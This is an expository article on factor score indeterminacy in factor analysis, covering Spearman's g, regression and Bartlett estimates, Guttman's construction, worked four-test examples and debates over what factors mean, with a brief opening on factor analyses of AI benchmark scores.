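Researchers now run the same analyses on AI language models, using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) instead of mental tests. Most of these analyses find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. A single factor cannot be rotated. For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first unrotated principal component explained 90% of the variance. Removing the trend over release dates lowered this to 77%, so part of the general factor reflects newer models doing better across the benchmarks.

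In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), Maimon, Cohen and colleagues found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They assumed the factors were uncorrelated and recommended rotations such as varimax, which tends to split a general factor into several. They also used the eigenvalue-above-1 rule, which often keeps too many factors.

The scale of the scores also affects whether one factor dominates. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted five factors to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of reasoning tasks. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance and correlated with model size. After a logistic transformation, which stretches differences near the floor and ceiling of a test, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. These three could still share a general factor if they correlate.

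AI models are also not a random sample of independent individuals, because many are variants of one another. Kearns describes an earlier analysis that cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones. Krakauer points out that developers train models on overlapping data and optimise them for known benchmarks, and either practice could produce positive correlations without any general ability.

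## Scoring people on a factor

After settling the loadings and the rotation, an analyst still has to give each person a value on each factor, called a factor score. A school that measures g, for example, wants to know which pupils have more of it. Even exact loadings for the whole population can't determine these scores.

### Wilson's objection

Spearman talked about his new book at a dinner at Harvard, where Edwin Wilson tried to explain to him that g might not be unique. Nobody at the table could follow the argument. Wilson published it in 1928, in his review of the book and in a paper called *On Hierarchical Correlation Systems*, and went on arguing about it for more than a decade.

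He started from the shortage of equations. In the four-test example, each person has four known scores but five unknown values, g and four specific factors. If Ben scores .9, 1.1, .4 and .2, a g of 1 makes his specific factors .1, .4, −.2 and −.3. A g of 0 makes them equal to his test scores, and any other value of g also fits.

The model's assumptions about variances and correlations restrict g across the whole population, but Wilson claimed that infinitely many versions of g satisfy them.

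Spearman replied that the doubt would disappear if the battery included one more test that correlated perfectly with g. His textbook example with the test of finding opposites was such a battery. But such a test would make all the others unnecessary, and no real test is free of measurement error.

The mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio agreed with Wilson on the algebra. According to Peeters, he showed in the early 1930s that g splits into a part the tests determine and a part they do not, and that varying the undetermined part produces different variables that can all serve as g. He also showed that the undetermined part vanishes as the number of tests grows to infinity, a result that later became a standard defence of the factor model. In 1935 he proposed approximate general and specific factors with no undetermined part.

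Thomson treated the matter as one of estimation. His textbook describes factors as "not real but as it were fictitious tests", each of which the psychologist approximates by weighting the real tests so that their unwanted aspects tend to cancel. He also wrote papers on the meaning of "i", the symbol for the undetermined part of g. *The origin of factor scores* (2009) defends his approach as "on the right lines", despite his inadequate tools and concepts.

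*Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's* (Steiger, 1979) describes how psychologists lost track of this debate while developing and popularising analyses with several factors, and how the same arguments came back forty years later. *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy* (Waller, 2023) reports that many textbooks on multivariate statistics present the factor model but few mention the indeterminacy problem, so a researcher can learn the method properly without hearing of it.

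### Two ways to estimate a score

Thomson's solution, the regression estimate, is the weighted sum of the tests that correlates most highly with the factor. With several factors the formula is

ξ̂ = ΦΛ′Σ⁻¹x

With one factor, it simplifies. Write S for the sum of λ²/(1 − λ²) over the tests, where each term is the test's communality divided by its unique variance. A test's weight is then λ/(1 − λ²), divided by 1 + S. The squared correlation between the estimate and the factor is

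ρ² = S / (1 + S)

and ρ itself is the determinacy of the factor.

Maurice Bartlett proposed a different estimate in 1937. He wanted the estimates for people with the same true factor score to average out to that score. *Perfect inter-correlations of factor score predictors* (2015) gives this condition as B′Λ = I, where B holds the weights. Bartlett's estimate has the smallest error of all those that meet the condition. With one factor, its weights are the regression weights with S in place of 1 + S.

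| Test | λ²/(1 − λ²) | Regression weight | Bartlett weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.778 | .480 | .611 |
| 2 | .961 | .296 | .378 |
| 3 | .562 | .202 | .258 |
| 4 | .333 | .144 | .183 |

For the four tests, S = 3.634, so ρ² = 3.634/4.634 = .784 and ρ = .886. Test 1 contributes almost half of S because the ratio rises steeply as a loading gets close to 1.

The regression estimate shrinks scores toward the mean. Someone whose true g is 2 receives, on average, an estimate of .784 × 2 = 1.57. Bartlett's estimate averages 2 for that person, but it varies more around the true value. With a single factor, one estimate is a multiple of the other, so both rank people in the same order.

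Neither estimate can be the factor itself, because each violates something that the model requires:

| Quantity | Required value | Regression | Bartlett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the factor | 1 | .784 | 1.275 |
| Covariance of the factor with the unique part of test 1 | 0 | .173 | 0 |
| Covariance between the unique parts of tests 1 and 2 | 0 | −.121 | −.154 |

The unique part of each test score here is what remains after subtracting the test's loading times the estimate. Of the two estimates, only Bartlett's is uncorrelated with the unique parts, as the model requires. Both have the wrong variance and leave the unique parts correlated with one another. Rescaling the regression estimate to a variance of 1 fixes the first row of the table but not the others.

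With several factors, the two methods can rank people differently. In the six-test example, suppose the analyst chooses the uncorrelated-groups solution, with loadings of .7 and .3. Although the factors are uncorrelated, their regression estimates correlate .24 and their Bartlett estimates correlate −.24. If the factors are verbal and spatial ability, a person who is one standard deviation above average in verbal ability and average in spatial ability has an expected regression estimate of .17 on the spatial factor. Bartlett's condition makes the expected estimate 0.

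### Constructing exact scores

In 1952, H. Kestelman generalised Piaggio's work by constructing scores that satisfy every requirement of the model for several uncorrelated factors. Louis Guttman extended the result to correlated factors in 1955.

Suppose f is any variable that satisfies the model with the given loadings. Its covariance with test i must be λ_i, because x_i = λ_i f + ε_i and f does not correlate with ε_i. The regression weights depend only on these covariances and Σ, so every possible f has the same regression estimate, f̂. The residual, d = f − f̂, does not correlate with any of the tests and has variance 1 − ρ².

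The argument also runs in the other direction. Take any variable d that does not correlate with the tests and has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². Define

f = f̂ + d
ε_i = x_i − λ_i f

and check each requirement in turn:

- The variance of f is ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1.
- The covariance of f with ε_i is λ_i − λ_i × 1 = 0.
- The covariance of ε_i with ε_j is r_ij − λ_iλ_j − λ_iλ_j + λ_iλ_j = r_ij − λ_iλ_j, which is 0 because the loadings reproduce the correlations.

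So f is a valid common factor with exactly the right loadings. The argument doesn't depend on where d comes from, so a random number generator can produce it. If the model also requires normal distributions, the random numbers have to be normal and independent of the tests, but infinitely many sets of numbers still meet these conditions.

With m factors, d becomes a column of m variables whose covariance matrix is Φ − ΦΛ′Σ⁻¹ΛΦ. In Peeters's version, d is a square root of this matrix times a column of m arbitrary variables that each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with the tests and with one another.

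How different can two valid factors be? Both contain f̂, so their correlation is ρ² plus the covariance of their leftover parts. That covariance is lowest when one leftover part is the exact negative of the other, as in f̂ + d and f̂ − d. Their correlation is then

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

which is the minimum correlation. For the four tests it is 2 × .784 − 1 = .568.

### The cone

If we draw each variable as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, the cosine of the angle between two arrows is their correlation. The regression estimate for the four tests has length .886. The arrow for d has length .465 and is at a right angle to the estimate and to every test. Adding the two arrows gives a factor of length 1.

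There are infinitely many directions at right angles to all the tests, and each gives a different factor. The arrows for these factors form a cone around the estimate. For the four tests, each arrow is 27.7 degrees from the estimate, and two arrows on opposite sides of the cone are 55.4 degrees apart, an angle whose cosine is .568. The data don't determine where on this cone the factor lies. In 1996 the psychologist Michael Maraun made these alternatives the basis of an argument about what factor names can mean.

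The cone opens quickly as determinacy falls:

| Determinacy ρ | Minimum correlation |
|---|---|
| .95 | .81 |
| .90 | .62 |
| .80 | .28 |
| .71 | 0 |
| .60 | −.28 |

Even a correlation of .80 between the estimated scores and the factor is compatible with two sets of true scores that share only 8% of their variance. At .71, the cone of possible true scores around the estimate has a half-angle of 45 degrees, so two sets on opposite sides of it are uncorrelated.

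### Four people ranked two ways

Coin tosses can supply the arbitrary part, d, with each person getting +.465 for heads and −.465 for tails. The variance of d is then .216, which is 1 − ρ² for the four tests, and the tosses don't correlate with the test scores. Set A uses these values, and Set B swaps heads and tails.

| Person | Four test scores | Estimate | Coin | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
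| Anna | 1.2, .8, .5, 1.0 | 1.06 | tails | .59 | 1.52 |
| Ben | .9, 1.1, .4, .2 | .87 | heads | 1.33 | .40 |
| Carla | .3, .6, 1.0, .5 | .60 | heads | 1.06 | .13 |
| David | 0, .2, −.3, .6 | .08 | tails | −.38 | .55 |

In Set A, the order is Ben, Carla, Anna, David. In Set B, it is Anna, David, Ben, Carla. Across the population, both sets have the right variance and loadings, and uncorrelated unique factors.

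Sets A and B give different explanations for people's scores. In Set A, Ben has a high g, and his unique factors on tests 1 and 2 are −.17 and .17. In Set B, his g is only moderate, and he did well on those tests because he has specific talents of .58 and .82 for them. The four scores give no reason to prefer either explanation.

These four people are not unusual. If the scores are normally distributed, two sets of scores that correlate .568 rank 31% of all pairs of people in opposite orders. With coin tosses the share differs a little, but a school that ranked its pupils by Set A would still often disagree with one that used Set B, even though both had applied the model correctly.

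A school would score pupils by the estimate, which gives everybody a definite rank. The order Anna, Ben, Carla, David is the best guess from the tests, but the model does not imply that Anna has more g than Ben.

An analyst with a finite sample can also make the construction exact by taking a column of random numbers, subtracting the part that the tests predict, and rescaling the remainder to the right variance. The resulting scores fit the sample as well as any others.

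### Rotation and weak factors

The degree of indeterminacy depends on the rotation, although every rotation fits equally well. The three solutions for the six-test example give:

| Factor | Determinacy ρ | Minimum correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Either uncorrelated group factor | .84 | .41 |
| General factor | .94 | .75 |
| Contrast | .73 | .07 |
| Either correlated group factor | .91 | .66 |

In the solution with a general factor and a contrast, the general factor is well determined but the contrast is barely determined. Two valid sets of contrast scores could rank nearly half of all pairs of people in opposite orders. The average minimum correlation is .41 for both uncorrelated solutions, so rotating uncorrelated axes only shifts the indeterminacy from one factor to another. Letting the factors correlate raises the average to .66, because the tests for one factor then help to estimate the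 other.

Peter Schönemann studied this average for uncorrelated factors in 1971. A year later, he and Wang derived bounds on it for correlated factors. The bounds depend on the eigenvalues of the factor correlation matrix. They also used empirical examples to indicate how much the problem matters in practice.

Indeterminacy is likely to matter most for weak factors. Suppose a factor has only three tests, with loadings of .5, and doesn't correlate with the other factors. Then S = 3 × .25/.75 = 1, so ρ² is .5 and the minimum correlation is 0. Two people could each compute valid scores for this factor and find that their scores are uncorrelated. With three loadings of .4, which Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues counted as substantial in their checks, the minimum correlation is −.27. Three tests per factor can therefore be enough to identify the loadings and still leave the scores almost entirely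 undetermined.

### Predicting an outside criterion

Researchers often want to know how a factor relates to something outside the battery, such as later exam marks. Suppose the marks, y, correlate .5 with the regression estimate, and no other weighting of the four tests predicts them better. One might expect the marks to correlate about .5 with g as well.

Standardise y and split it into the part that the estimate predicts and a remainder e, which does not correlate with the tests and has variance 1 − .5² = .75. The factor splits into f̂ and d in the same way. The correlation between the marks and the factor is then

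.5ρ + cov(e, d)

The first term is .5 × .886 = .443. The second is unknown, because both e and d lie outside what the tests measure. It can be anywhere from −.402 to .402, the product of their standard deviations (√.75 × √.216). The correlation between the marks and the factor can therefore be anywhere from .04 to .85.

Choosing d in proportion to e gives the upper limit. This builds the missing part of g from whatever else affects exam marks, and the resulting factor predicts the marks very well. Reversing the sign of d gives a factor that is almost useless for predicting them. Both factors have the same loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5.

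The width of the range depends on how well the tests predict the criterion:

| Criterion's correlation with the estimate | Lowest correlation with the factor | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| .1 | −.37 | .55 |
| .5 | .04 | .85 |
| .9 | .59 | 1.00 |

If the tests predict a criterion poorly, even the sign of its relation to the factor is uncertain.

Published studies nevertheless report a single value. It comes from models in which the criterion doesn't correlate with any test's unique factor, so that exam marks are treated like a fifth test of g. The correlation with the factor is then .5/.886 = .56. The data in the example can't contradict this assumption, because the marks correlate with the four tests in proportion to the loadings, as they would if it were true. But every other value in the range fits those correlations equally well. For the factor to correlate .85 with the marks, the marks would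 need a negative covariance with every unique factor, −.22 for test 1.

A psychologist may well find that implausible, and for a battery of varied tests it probably is. But this is a judgement about the subject matter, and it becomes doubtful whenever a test's specific content matters for the criterion. For example, a vocabulary test's unique factor could easily help predict marks in an English exam.

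This example shows that indeterminacy affects confirmatory as well as exploratory factor analysis, since both have the same shortfall of equations. It also shows that indeterminacy matters in studies that never compute scores, because the correlation between a factor and an outcome depends on which of the possible factors is meant. Peeters lists both points as ones that many users misunderstand.

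None of this affects prediction. A college can forecast exam marks by regressing them directly on the tests and reach a correlation of .5 without using g. The range from .04 to .85 applies to claims that the factor causes or explains the marks.

### When the scores are determined

Guttman's construction fails if 1 − ρ² is zero, because there is no arbitrary part to add. With one factor, this happens only in a Heywood case, where a test's unique variance is zero, so its term in S is infinite and ρ equals 1. Spearman hoped for such a test as a perfect measure of g.

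With several factors, one such test is usually not enough. Suppose a test with no unique variance loads .8 and .6 on two uncorrelated factors. Its score equals .8 times the first factor plus .6 times the second, which does not determine either factor separately. If another such test loads .6 and .8, the analyst can solve the two equations for both factors. A test with no unique variance that loads only on the first factor would determine that factor but not the second.

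*Conditions for factor (in)determinacy in factor analysis* (Krijnen, Dijkstra and Gill, 1998) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite set of tests to determine a factor exactly. It also extends Guttman's proof to Heywood cases, where some unique variances are zero, so a factor that fails these conditions is indeterminate even in those cases.

Spearman's data come close to a Heywood case. A one-factor fit to his 1904 table gives classics a loading of about .96, which makes S about 19 and the minimum correlation about .90. But more than half of S comes from classics, and a sample of 33 boys is too small to estimate that loading precisely, so g may be less well determined than it seems. If the loading were .90, the minimum correlation would be about .85. Without classics, and with the other loadings unchanged, it would be about .78.

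## Working with undetermined factor scores

No real test measures g perfectly, so anyone who needs factor scores must accept some indeterminacy. Analysts can reduce it by adding tests, report it as uncertainty, or do without scores meant to measure a factor.

### Adding tests

With one factor, the minimum correlation depends only on S, the sum over the tests of communality divided by unique variance. Substituting ρ² = S/(1 + S) into 2ρ² − 1 gives

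minimum correlation = (S − 1)/(S + 1)

For the minimum correlation between two equally valid sets of factor scores to reach .9, S, the sum of each test's squared loading divided by its unique variance, has to be 19. The tests in the four-test example contribute about .91 each on average, so a battery needs about 21 tests of the same quality.

| Number of tests | ρ² | Minimum correlation |
|---|---|---|
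| 4 | .78 | .57 |
| 8 | .88 | .76 |
| 12 | .92 | .83 |
| 21 | .95 | .90 |
| 40 | .97 | .95 |

Weaker tests are much less efficient. A test with a loading of .4 adds only .19 to S, so reaching .9 takes 100 such tests. The new tests must also share nothing with the old ones except the factor. Four rewordings of one vocabulary test would share their specific content, which would appear as a group factor instead of improving the measurement of g.

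Adding tests makes a g at the top of a hierarchy more determinate only up to a point. With unlimited tests for each of the three group factors that load .8, .7 and .6 on g, the group factors would be fixed exactly, but g would still have only three indicators, giving S = 3.30 and a minimum correlation of .54. Only tests of new kinds of ability would raise the minimum correlation further. Eight group factors with loadings of .7, for example, would bring it to .77. Peeters therefore warns that higher-order factors are likely to be highly indeterminate.

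### The infinite domain

In the late 1970s, Stanley Mulaik and Roderick McDonald defended the factor model by treating a battery as a sample from an unlimited domain of tests that all measure the same factor. S is infinite for the whole domain, so the domain determines the factor completely. Scores from a finite battery then estimate a definite quantity, much as a sample mean estimates a population mean.

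The domain is hard to define. Steiger complains that supporters of this argument never explain how to do it without circularity. If the domain is "all tests that measure g", the definition already assumes there is one g to measure.

In the four-test example, the two sets of factor scores constructed by coin tosses, A and B, correlate .568. Suppose one researcher extends the battery with tests that load .7 on g as defined by Set A, and another adds tests that load .7 on g as defined by Set B. Both kinds of new test correlate .56, .49, .42 and .35 with the original four. Each extended battery fits a one-factor model and determines its own g more precisely as it grows. The researchers would discover the disagreement only by giving both kinds of new test to the same people. A new test from one battery would then correlate .7 × .7 × .568 = .28 with a new test from the other, instead of the .49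 expected if they measured the same factor.

So four tests don't determine their domain, even though a domain determines its factor. In 1990 Mulaik proposed a series of studies in which researchers add new tests and check whether the earlier factors remain. Steiger answers that the factors would still be only as determinate as the largest battery so far makes them. He adds that if the earlier factors didn't remain, researchers could blame tests from the wrong domain, a different population or sampling error, and could rarely test these excuses.

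He is right that tests nobody has given yet can't improve today's scores. But he undervalues the series of studies, which could expose a conflict like the one between Sets A and B. If the factors stayed consistent as many new tests were added, that would be evidence that they don't depend on one researcher's choice of tests.

### Peeters's limit theorem

Peeters proves a general version of the infinite-domain result. He assumes that the number of factors is known and that the unique variances and rotation are settled. As the number of tests grows, the model must also continue to hold, and:

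- the number of factors must stay finite;
- each factor must keep a fixed share of the tests, so that its own number of tests grows without limit;
- every nonzero loading, divided by the square root of the test's unique variance, must stay above some positive minimum in absolute size;
- if unique factors correlate, their effects on these ratios must not cancel exactly.

Under these conditions, the regression estimates converge to the factors, and all the alternative sets of scores converge to one another. This doesn't require normal distributions. With one factor, this happens because each test adds at least a fixed amount to S, so S eventually exceeds any limit. The third condition prevents the tests from becoming too weak too quickly. If the first test added 1 to S, the next a half, the next a quarter and so on, S would never exceed 2 and the minimum correlation would never exceed .33.

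The theorem also implies that if every test has some unique variance, any finite number of tests can only partly determine the factor scores.

None of this resolves Steiger's charge of circularity, because the theorem assumes that every new test fits the same model. Peeters does not expect factor analysis to find usable factors in an arbitrary collection of items. He wants researchers to choose variables with some idea of what they are investigating, and doubts that the model suits traditional behavioural surveys. He recommends the model for data with hundreds or thousands of variables, such as high-resolution images, and gives an algorithm for cases with more variables than people. A typical battery of mental tests has far fewer variables.

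### Treating the score as uncertain

The statistician David Bartholomew treated a person's factor score as a random variable, whose distribution becomes narrower once we know the test scores. He thought that many psychometricians had wrongly treated it as an unknown constant. Before testing, g has a prior distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After testing, in the four-test example, its posterior distribution is normal, with the regression estimate as its mean and a standard deviation of √(1 − .784) = .465.

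Anna's estimate is 1.06, so her g lies between .15 and 1.97 with 95% probability. Ben's estimate is .87 and David's is .08. If the errors in these estimates are independent, the probability that Anna has more g than Ben is only 61%, and the probability that she has more than David is 93%. A school would learn more from these probabilities than from the ranking alone.

Peeters agrees that analysts should report this uncertainty, but argues that doing so does not solve the core problem, because the estimates still violate the model's assumptions and other sets of scores remain plausible. Anna's g, for example, is .59 in Set A and 1.52 in Set B, each exactly one posterior standard deviation from her estimate.

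Both sides use the same quantity, 1 − ρ². Bartholomew's approach is adequate if there is one variable g and the only question is Anna's value on it. But the approach assumes that this variable exists, which the alternative constructions put in doubt.

Some researchers draw random scores, called plausible values, for each person from the posterior distribution. Each draw adds a random part with variance .216 to the estimate, so a set with one draw per person is one of the valid sets of factor scores. Two independent sets correlate .784. If the analyst ignores exam marks when drawing the values, the random part is unrelated to the marks. In the earlier example, the marks would then correlate .44 with the plausible values.

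In *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty*, Rigdon, Becker and Sarstedt (2019) argue that factor indeterminacy is a kind of uncertainty studied in metrology, the science of measurement in the physical sciences, because it makes the link between a factor and the concept it represents less certain. Metrologists attach an uncertainty to every measurement, and this includes more than random error. Rigdon and colleagues want psychologists to quantify factor indeterminacy so that they can reduce it over time.

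Factor scores can remain indeterminate even when the tests contain no random error. Suppose that half of each test's unique variance is random error and the other half is a specific ability. Averaging people's results over more and more repetitions of the same four tests would eliminate the random error and double S. The minimum correlation would rise from .57 to .76 but no higher, even though the averaged scores would be perfectly reliable.

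The figure of .465 is correct only if the model is, and it cannot be checked directly because nobody's true g is known. The model can fail if people differ in their loadings. For example, one person may solve a puzzle mainly by reasoning, while another relies on other traits. Beauducel, Hilger and Weide (2025) cite research showing that such differences can lower determinacy considerably, although the correlation matrix may look the same as if everyone had identical loadings. They estimate each person's loadings by repeating the factor analysis without that person, and adjust the scores only if a statistical test suggests that loadings differ. In their simulations, this raised determinacy when the differences were substantial. But their test allows a false-alarm rate of up to 25%, so the method will sometimes adjust scores for differences that do not exist.

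### Components and total scores

Analysts can avoid the indeterminacy entirely by using components. In 1976, Peter Schönemann and Steiger described regression components, which keep the form of the factor model but require each "factor" to be a weighted sum of the tests. The analyst chooses a table of weights, B, and the loadings follow as

ΣB(B′ΣB)⁻¹

In the four-test example, B could contain the regression weights for g. After rescaling to a variance of 1, the component has loadings of .90, .79, .68 and .56, and every person's score on it is exact. These scores are the old regression estimates on a different scale, but they are no longer meant to measure an ability behind the tests. Like any component, this one cannot fully account for the correlations between the tests.

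The simplest component is the total score. In *Thinking twice about sum scores*, McNeish and Wolf (2020) argue that adding up items amounts to using a factor model in which all items have equal loadings and equal unique variances, so researchers should justify a total as they would any other model. One of their examples is the Beck Depression Inventory. Its manual tells users to add up all 21 items and apply cut-offs to the total, but its main validation paper supports two factors with unequal loadings.

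McNeish and Wolf illustrated the consequences with six tests from Holzinger and Swineford's data. On a single common factor, the three verbal tests loaded about .8 and the three speed tests loaded between .17 and .26. Two students with the same total of 28 had factor scores of 1.43 and −.88.

However, the one-factor model fitted these data badly, and much of the contrast therefore comes from adding up two different abilities. The first student scored 15 on the verbal tests and 13 on the speed tests, and the second scored 6 and 22. Two separate totals would have shown this without any factor scores. When McNeish and Wolf fitted two factors, the totals for each group of tests shared 99% and 96% of their variance with the corresponding factor scores. Even at 96%, people with the same total could differ by about half a standard deviation in their factor scores, which could matter for a high-stakes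 decision.

Other psychometricians replied that a total score doesn't require equal loadings. They considered it more important that one factor underlies the items, in which case researchers can calculate the total's reliability from unequal loadings. They added that totals are easier to compare across studies because factor-score weights change from sample to sample.

The reply is convincing for batteries like the four-test example. The total correlates .87 with g, compared with .89 for the best possible weighting. It correlates .98 with the regression estimate and ranks Anna, Ben, Carla and David in the same order. But the total is exact only as a total, and a school that uses it to measure g faces slightly more uncertainty than with the regression estimate.

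### Modelling relations without scores

Researchers who study relations between abilities rather than individuals often use structural equation models, which estimate the relations among factors and outcomes directly from the covariances, without computing factor scores.

One reason to do this is that regression estimates distort the correlations between factors. Beauducel, Hilger and Kuhl (2023), in *The trade-off between factor score determinacy and the preservation of inter-factor correlations*, measured this distortion in 672 artificial populations. They varied the number of factors (3, 6 or 9), the main loadings (.40 to .70), the factor correlations (0 to .60), the number of tests per factor (5 or 10), and whether there were small secondary loadings. The true factor correlations averaged .30, but the correlations between regression estimates averaged .41 when the main loadings were .40,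 and .34 when they were .70.

Beauducel and colleagues also tested scores that McDonald designed in 1981 to have exactly the same correlations as the factors. These scores lost only about .01 of determinacy on average. The pattern was similar in 324 further conditions with 1,000 random samples each, and in real data from 242 schoolchildren who answered questions on gender roles three times. They therefore recommend regression estimates for immediate decisions about individuals, and suggest that correlation-preserving scores may be better as input for further analyses.

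A structural equation model avoids the distortion but not the indeterminacy. The correlation of .56 between exam marks and g, for example, still depends on the assumption that the marks don't correlate with any test's unique factor.

The data can sometimes contradict this assumption. The model predicts that the marks correlate .45 with test 1. If the actual correlation were .60, the poor fit would suggest that something specific to test 1 also affects marks. A good fit does not confirm the assumption, so a researcher who reports .56 should also defend the assumption on substantive grounds, for instance by showing that no test resembles the exam.

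### Which index to report

McDonald objected to the minimum correlation as an index of indeterminacy and preferred ρ², the proportion of the factor's variance that can be predicted from the tests. One argument for ρ² is that the minimum correlation describes only the worst case. If two researchers independently chose the undetermined parts of their factor scores, the two sets of scores would correlate ρ² on average.

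The indices give very different impressions. When the minimum correlation is 0, ρ² is still .50.

The more natural summary for randomly drawn scores is ρ². The minimum correlation is better for judging how far two interpretations of the same loadings could diverge, because researchers don't choose interpretations at random. Either index can be computed from the other, so it is easy to report both.

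### Deciding whether to use the scores

Beauducel and Hilger (2023), in *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?*, propose benchmarks for ρ². They consider .50 the least that researchers should accept, and .80 or .90 more reasonable. For one factor with p tests that all have the same loading λ,

ρ² = p / (1/λ² + p − 1)

and solving for λ gives the loading that each benchmark requires:

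| Number of tests | ρ² = .50 | ρ² = .80 | ρ² = .90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | .45 | .71 | .83 |
| 10 | .30 | .53 | .69 |
| 20 | .22 | .41 | .56 |

(For four tests and a ρ² of .90, Beauducel and Hilger's text gives a loading of .69, but this is the squared loading.)

Ordinary questionnaires often fall short of the higher benchmarks. Beauducel and colleagues generated random samples in which each factor had five main tests. The average determinacy was .69 with loadings of .40, .81 with loadings of .50 and .88 with loadings of .60. Squaring these gives .48, .66 and .77, so even loadings of .60 didn't quite reach the .80 benchmark.

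These results suggest a short procedure:

1. Compute ρ² for every factor, using the final rotation. The values are the diagonal entries of ΦΛ′Σ⁻¹ΛΦ. For a total score or any other substitute, use its own squared correlation with the factor. If the scoring removes a difference between groups, for example through separate norms, calculate ρ² afterwards. Beauducel and Hilger describe five tests with loadings of .60 and a group difference of .81 standard deviations on each test. Removing the difference lowers ρ² from .83 to .74, and restoring it takes about four more tests.
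2. Compare ρ² with the benchmarks. Below .50, two valid sets of scores can correlate negatively, and the analyst should not present any scores as measurements of the factor.
3. Match the use to the result. Between .50 and .80, scores may be good enough for rough comparisons between groups, but not for decisions about individuals. From .80 upwards, comparing individuals becomes more defensible, though .90 is a safer standard for selection or diagnosis.
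4. Report ρ², the minimum correlation and the scoring method, and give each individual's score with its posterior standard deviation.

The four-test battery has a ρ² of .784, just below the .80 benchmark. A school could use it to tell Anna from David, but should not choose between Anna and Ben based on their scores.

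## Deciding what a factor stands for

Even with enough tests to determine everyone's factor scores, a researcher would still have to decide what those scores measure. A psychologist who says that general intelligence explains how pupils did on four tests is claiming that a single variable exists, that it affects the test scores, and that "general intelligence" is the right name for it. The name can be wrong even if the first two claims are true.

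| Factor | Is it unique? | Does it cause the scores? | Is the name right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Body size", from hundreds of body measurements | Nearly | No | Yes |
| "Intelligence", from many written tests that all depend on reading skill | Nearly | Yes | No |
| "g", from the four-test example, if Spearman was right | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, body size is a total of lengths and widths, so it can't be what makes an arm long. In the second, reading ability is real and affects all the scores, but it isn't the ability the tests were meant to measure. In the third, the tests measure what Spearman thought they did, yet two valid sets of factor scores can correlate as low as .57.

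### Energy, fiction or cause

Spearman defined g by the correlations and treated its nature as a separate question. In *The Abilities of Man*, he suggested that g measures a supply of mental energy that the whole brain shares, and he compared the specific factors to engines that run on it. The idea had some independent support, because mental activities compete. Someone doing mental arithmetic follows a conversation less well, as expected if both tasks draw on a limited supply of energy, but limited attention would explain this just as well. Spearman also had no way to measure the energy except through g, so he could not use the hypothesis to predict anything about test scores that he couldn't already predict from g.

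Instrumentalists avoid this problem by treating a factor only as a device for summarising or predicting scores. The psychologist William Revelle, in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* (2023), calls factors "convenient fictions". He factored 19 body measurements from the United States Air Force, including leg length, waist and head circumference, and found group factors with a general factor above them. People don't usually take such a general factor to mean that size is a separate thing that causes long arms. Sixteen mental ability items gave much the same structure. The general factor accounted for 53% of the variance of the total score for the body measurements and 66% for the ability items.

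The analogy with body size is weaker than it looks, because arms and legs do have common causes, including genes and childhood nutrition. But there are several of these causes, and size is not one of them. Thomson's bonds and mutualism are specific accounts of how the same could be true of g.

Revelle's stronger argument is that pure factors are poor predictors. He used ten questions about household activities, five of them stereotypically feminine and five masculine, to predict people's gender. The two sets hardly correlate with each other (.06). Scales built from one set had a strong general factor (ω_h of .69 to .79) and correlated between .52 and .58 with gender. Scales that mixed the two sets had almost no general factor (.11 to .24) but correlated between .67 and .75. The arithmetic is simple. If two scales correlate .56 and .52 with gender and .06 with each other, their standardised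 sum correlates

(.56 + .52) / √(2 + 2 × .06) = .74

with gender. A designer who removes items because they don't share a factor with the rest throws this information away.

He found a similar pattern in personality data. He set the weights on 2,000 people and checked the predictions on 2,000 others. Predictions from five broad scales correlated .40 with self-rated health, and predictions from 27 narrower scales correlated .46. For exercise, the correlations were .25 and .33. This counts against relying on a few broad factors, but the 27 scales are also based on factors, and they use 135 items while the broad scales use 70. Twenty individually chosen items predicted health almost as well as the 27 scales (.43) and exercise equally well.

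The main objection to instrumentalism is that a good prediction doesn't show what would happen after a change. Revelle quotes the psychologist Jane Loevinger, who borrowed an example from the economist Jacob Marschak in which boiling a few eggs is enough to learn how long they take, but doing something new with eggs requires some chemistry. Revelle answers that boiling an egg is sometimes more important in practice. That is fair for a college that only wants to forecast exam marks, but a school deciding whether lessons in reasoning will also improve pupils' history marks needs to know what produces the correlation between reasoning and history marks.

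### Why the model seems to need realism

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that using the factor model involves taking a philosophical position. Psychologists use "latent variable" to mean both a symbol in the equations and a weighted sum of observed scores, and they connect the two by calling the sum an estimate of the variable. Calling it an estimate requires a view of what the variable is. The paper considers three: the variable exists independently of the measurements (realism), the human mind constructs it (constructivism), or it consists only of the operations that produce the scores (operationalism).

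They conclude that only realism makes the usual talk of estimation coherent. If g were simply the weighted sum of four tests, the sum would have nothing to estimate, and Anna's margin of error of .465 would have no true value to refer to. Adding a fifth test would not measure g more precisely, because it would replace one sum with another.

The argument shows what people have to assume when they use the model for measurement, but not that the assumption is true. Borsboom and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit doesn't prove that the latent variable exists, and that many different mechanisms can generate the same data. Revelle can therefore agree that the model makes sense only for realists, but conclude that people who aren't realists should stop using it and add up items instead.

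### Differences among people and processes within one person

Even a realist has to be careful about what g explains. Borsboom and colleagues imagine John, whose intelligence is two standard deviations below the mean, a level at which the model gives a .70 probability of answering "2 + 2 = ..." correctly. This could mean that John himself would succeed on 70% of attempts, or that 70% of people at his level always succeed and the rest always fail. Testing each person in a single session produces the same data in both cases.

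Psychologists can move from the second reading to the first only by assuming that the model has the same form within each person as across people. Borsboom and colleagues call this link "little more than an article of faith". Other researchers had already named the assumption local homogeneity and shown that it doesn't follow from the rest of the model. It also can't be tested, because an experimenter would have to give John the same item many times and erase his memory after each attempt.

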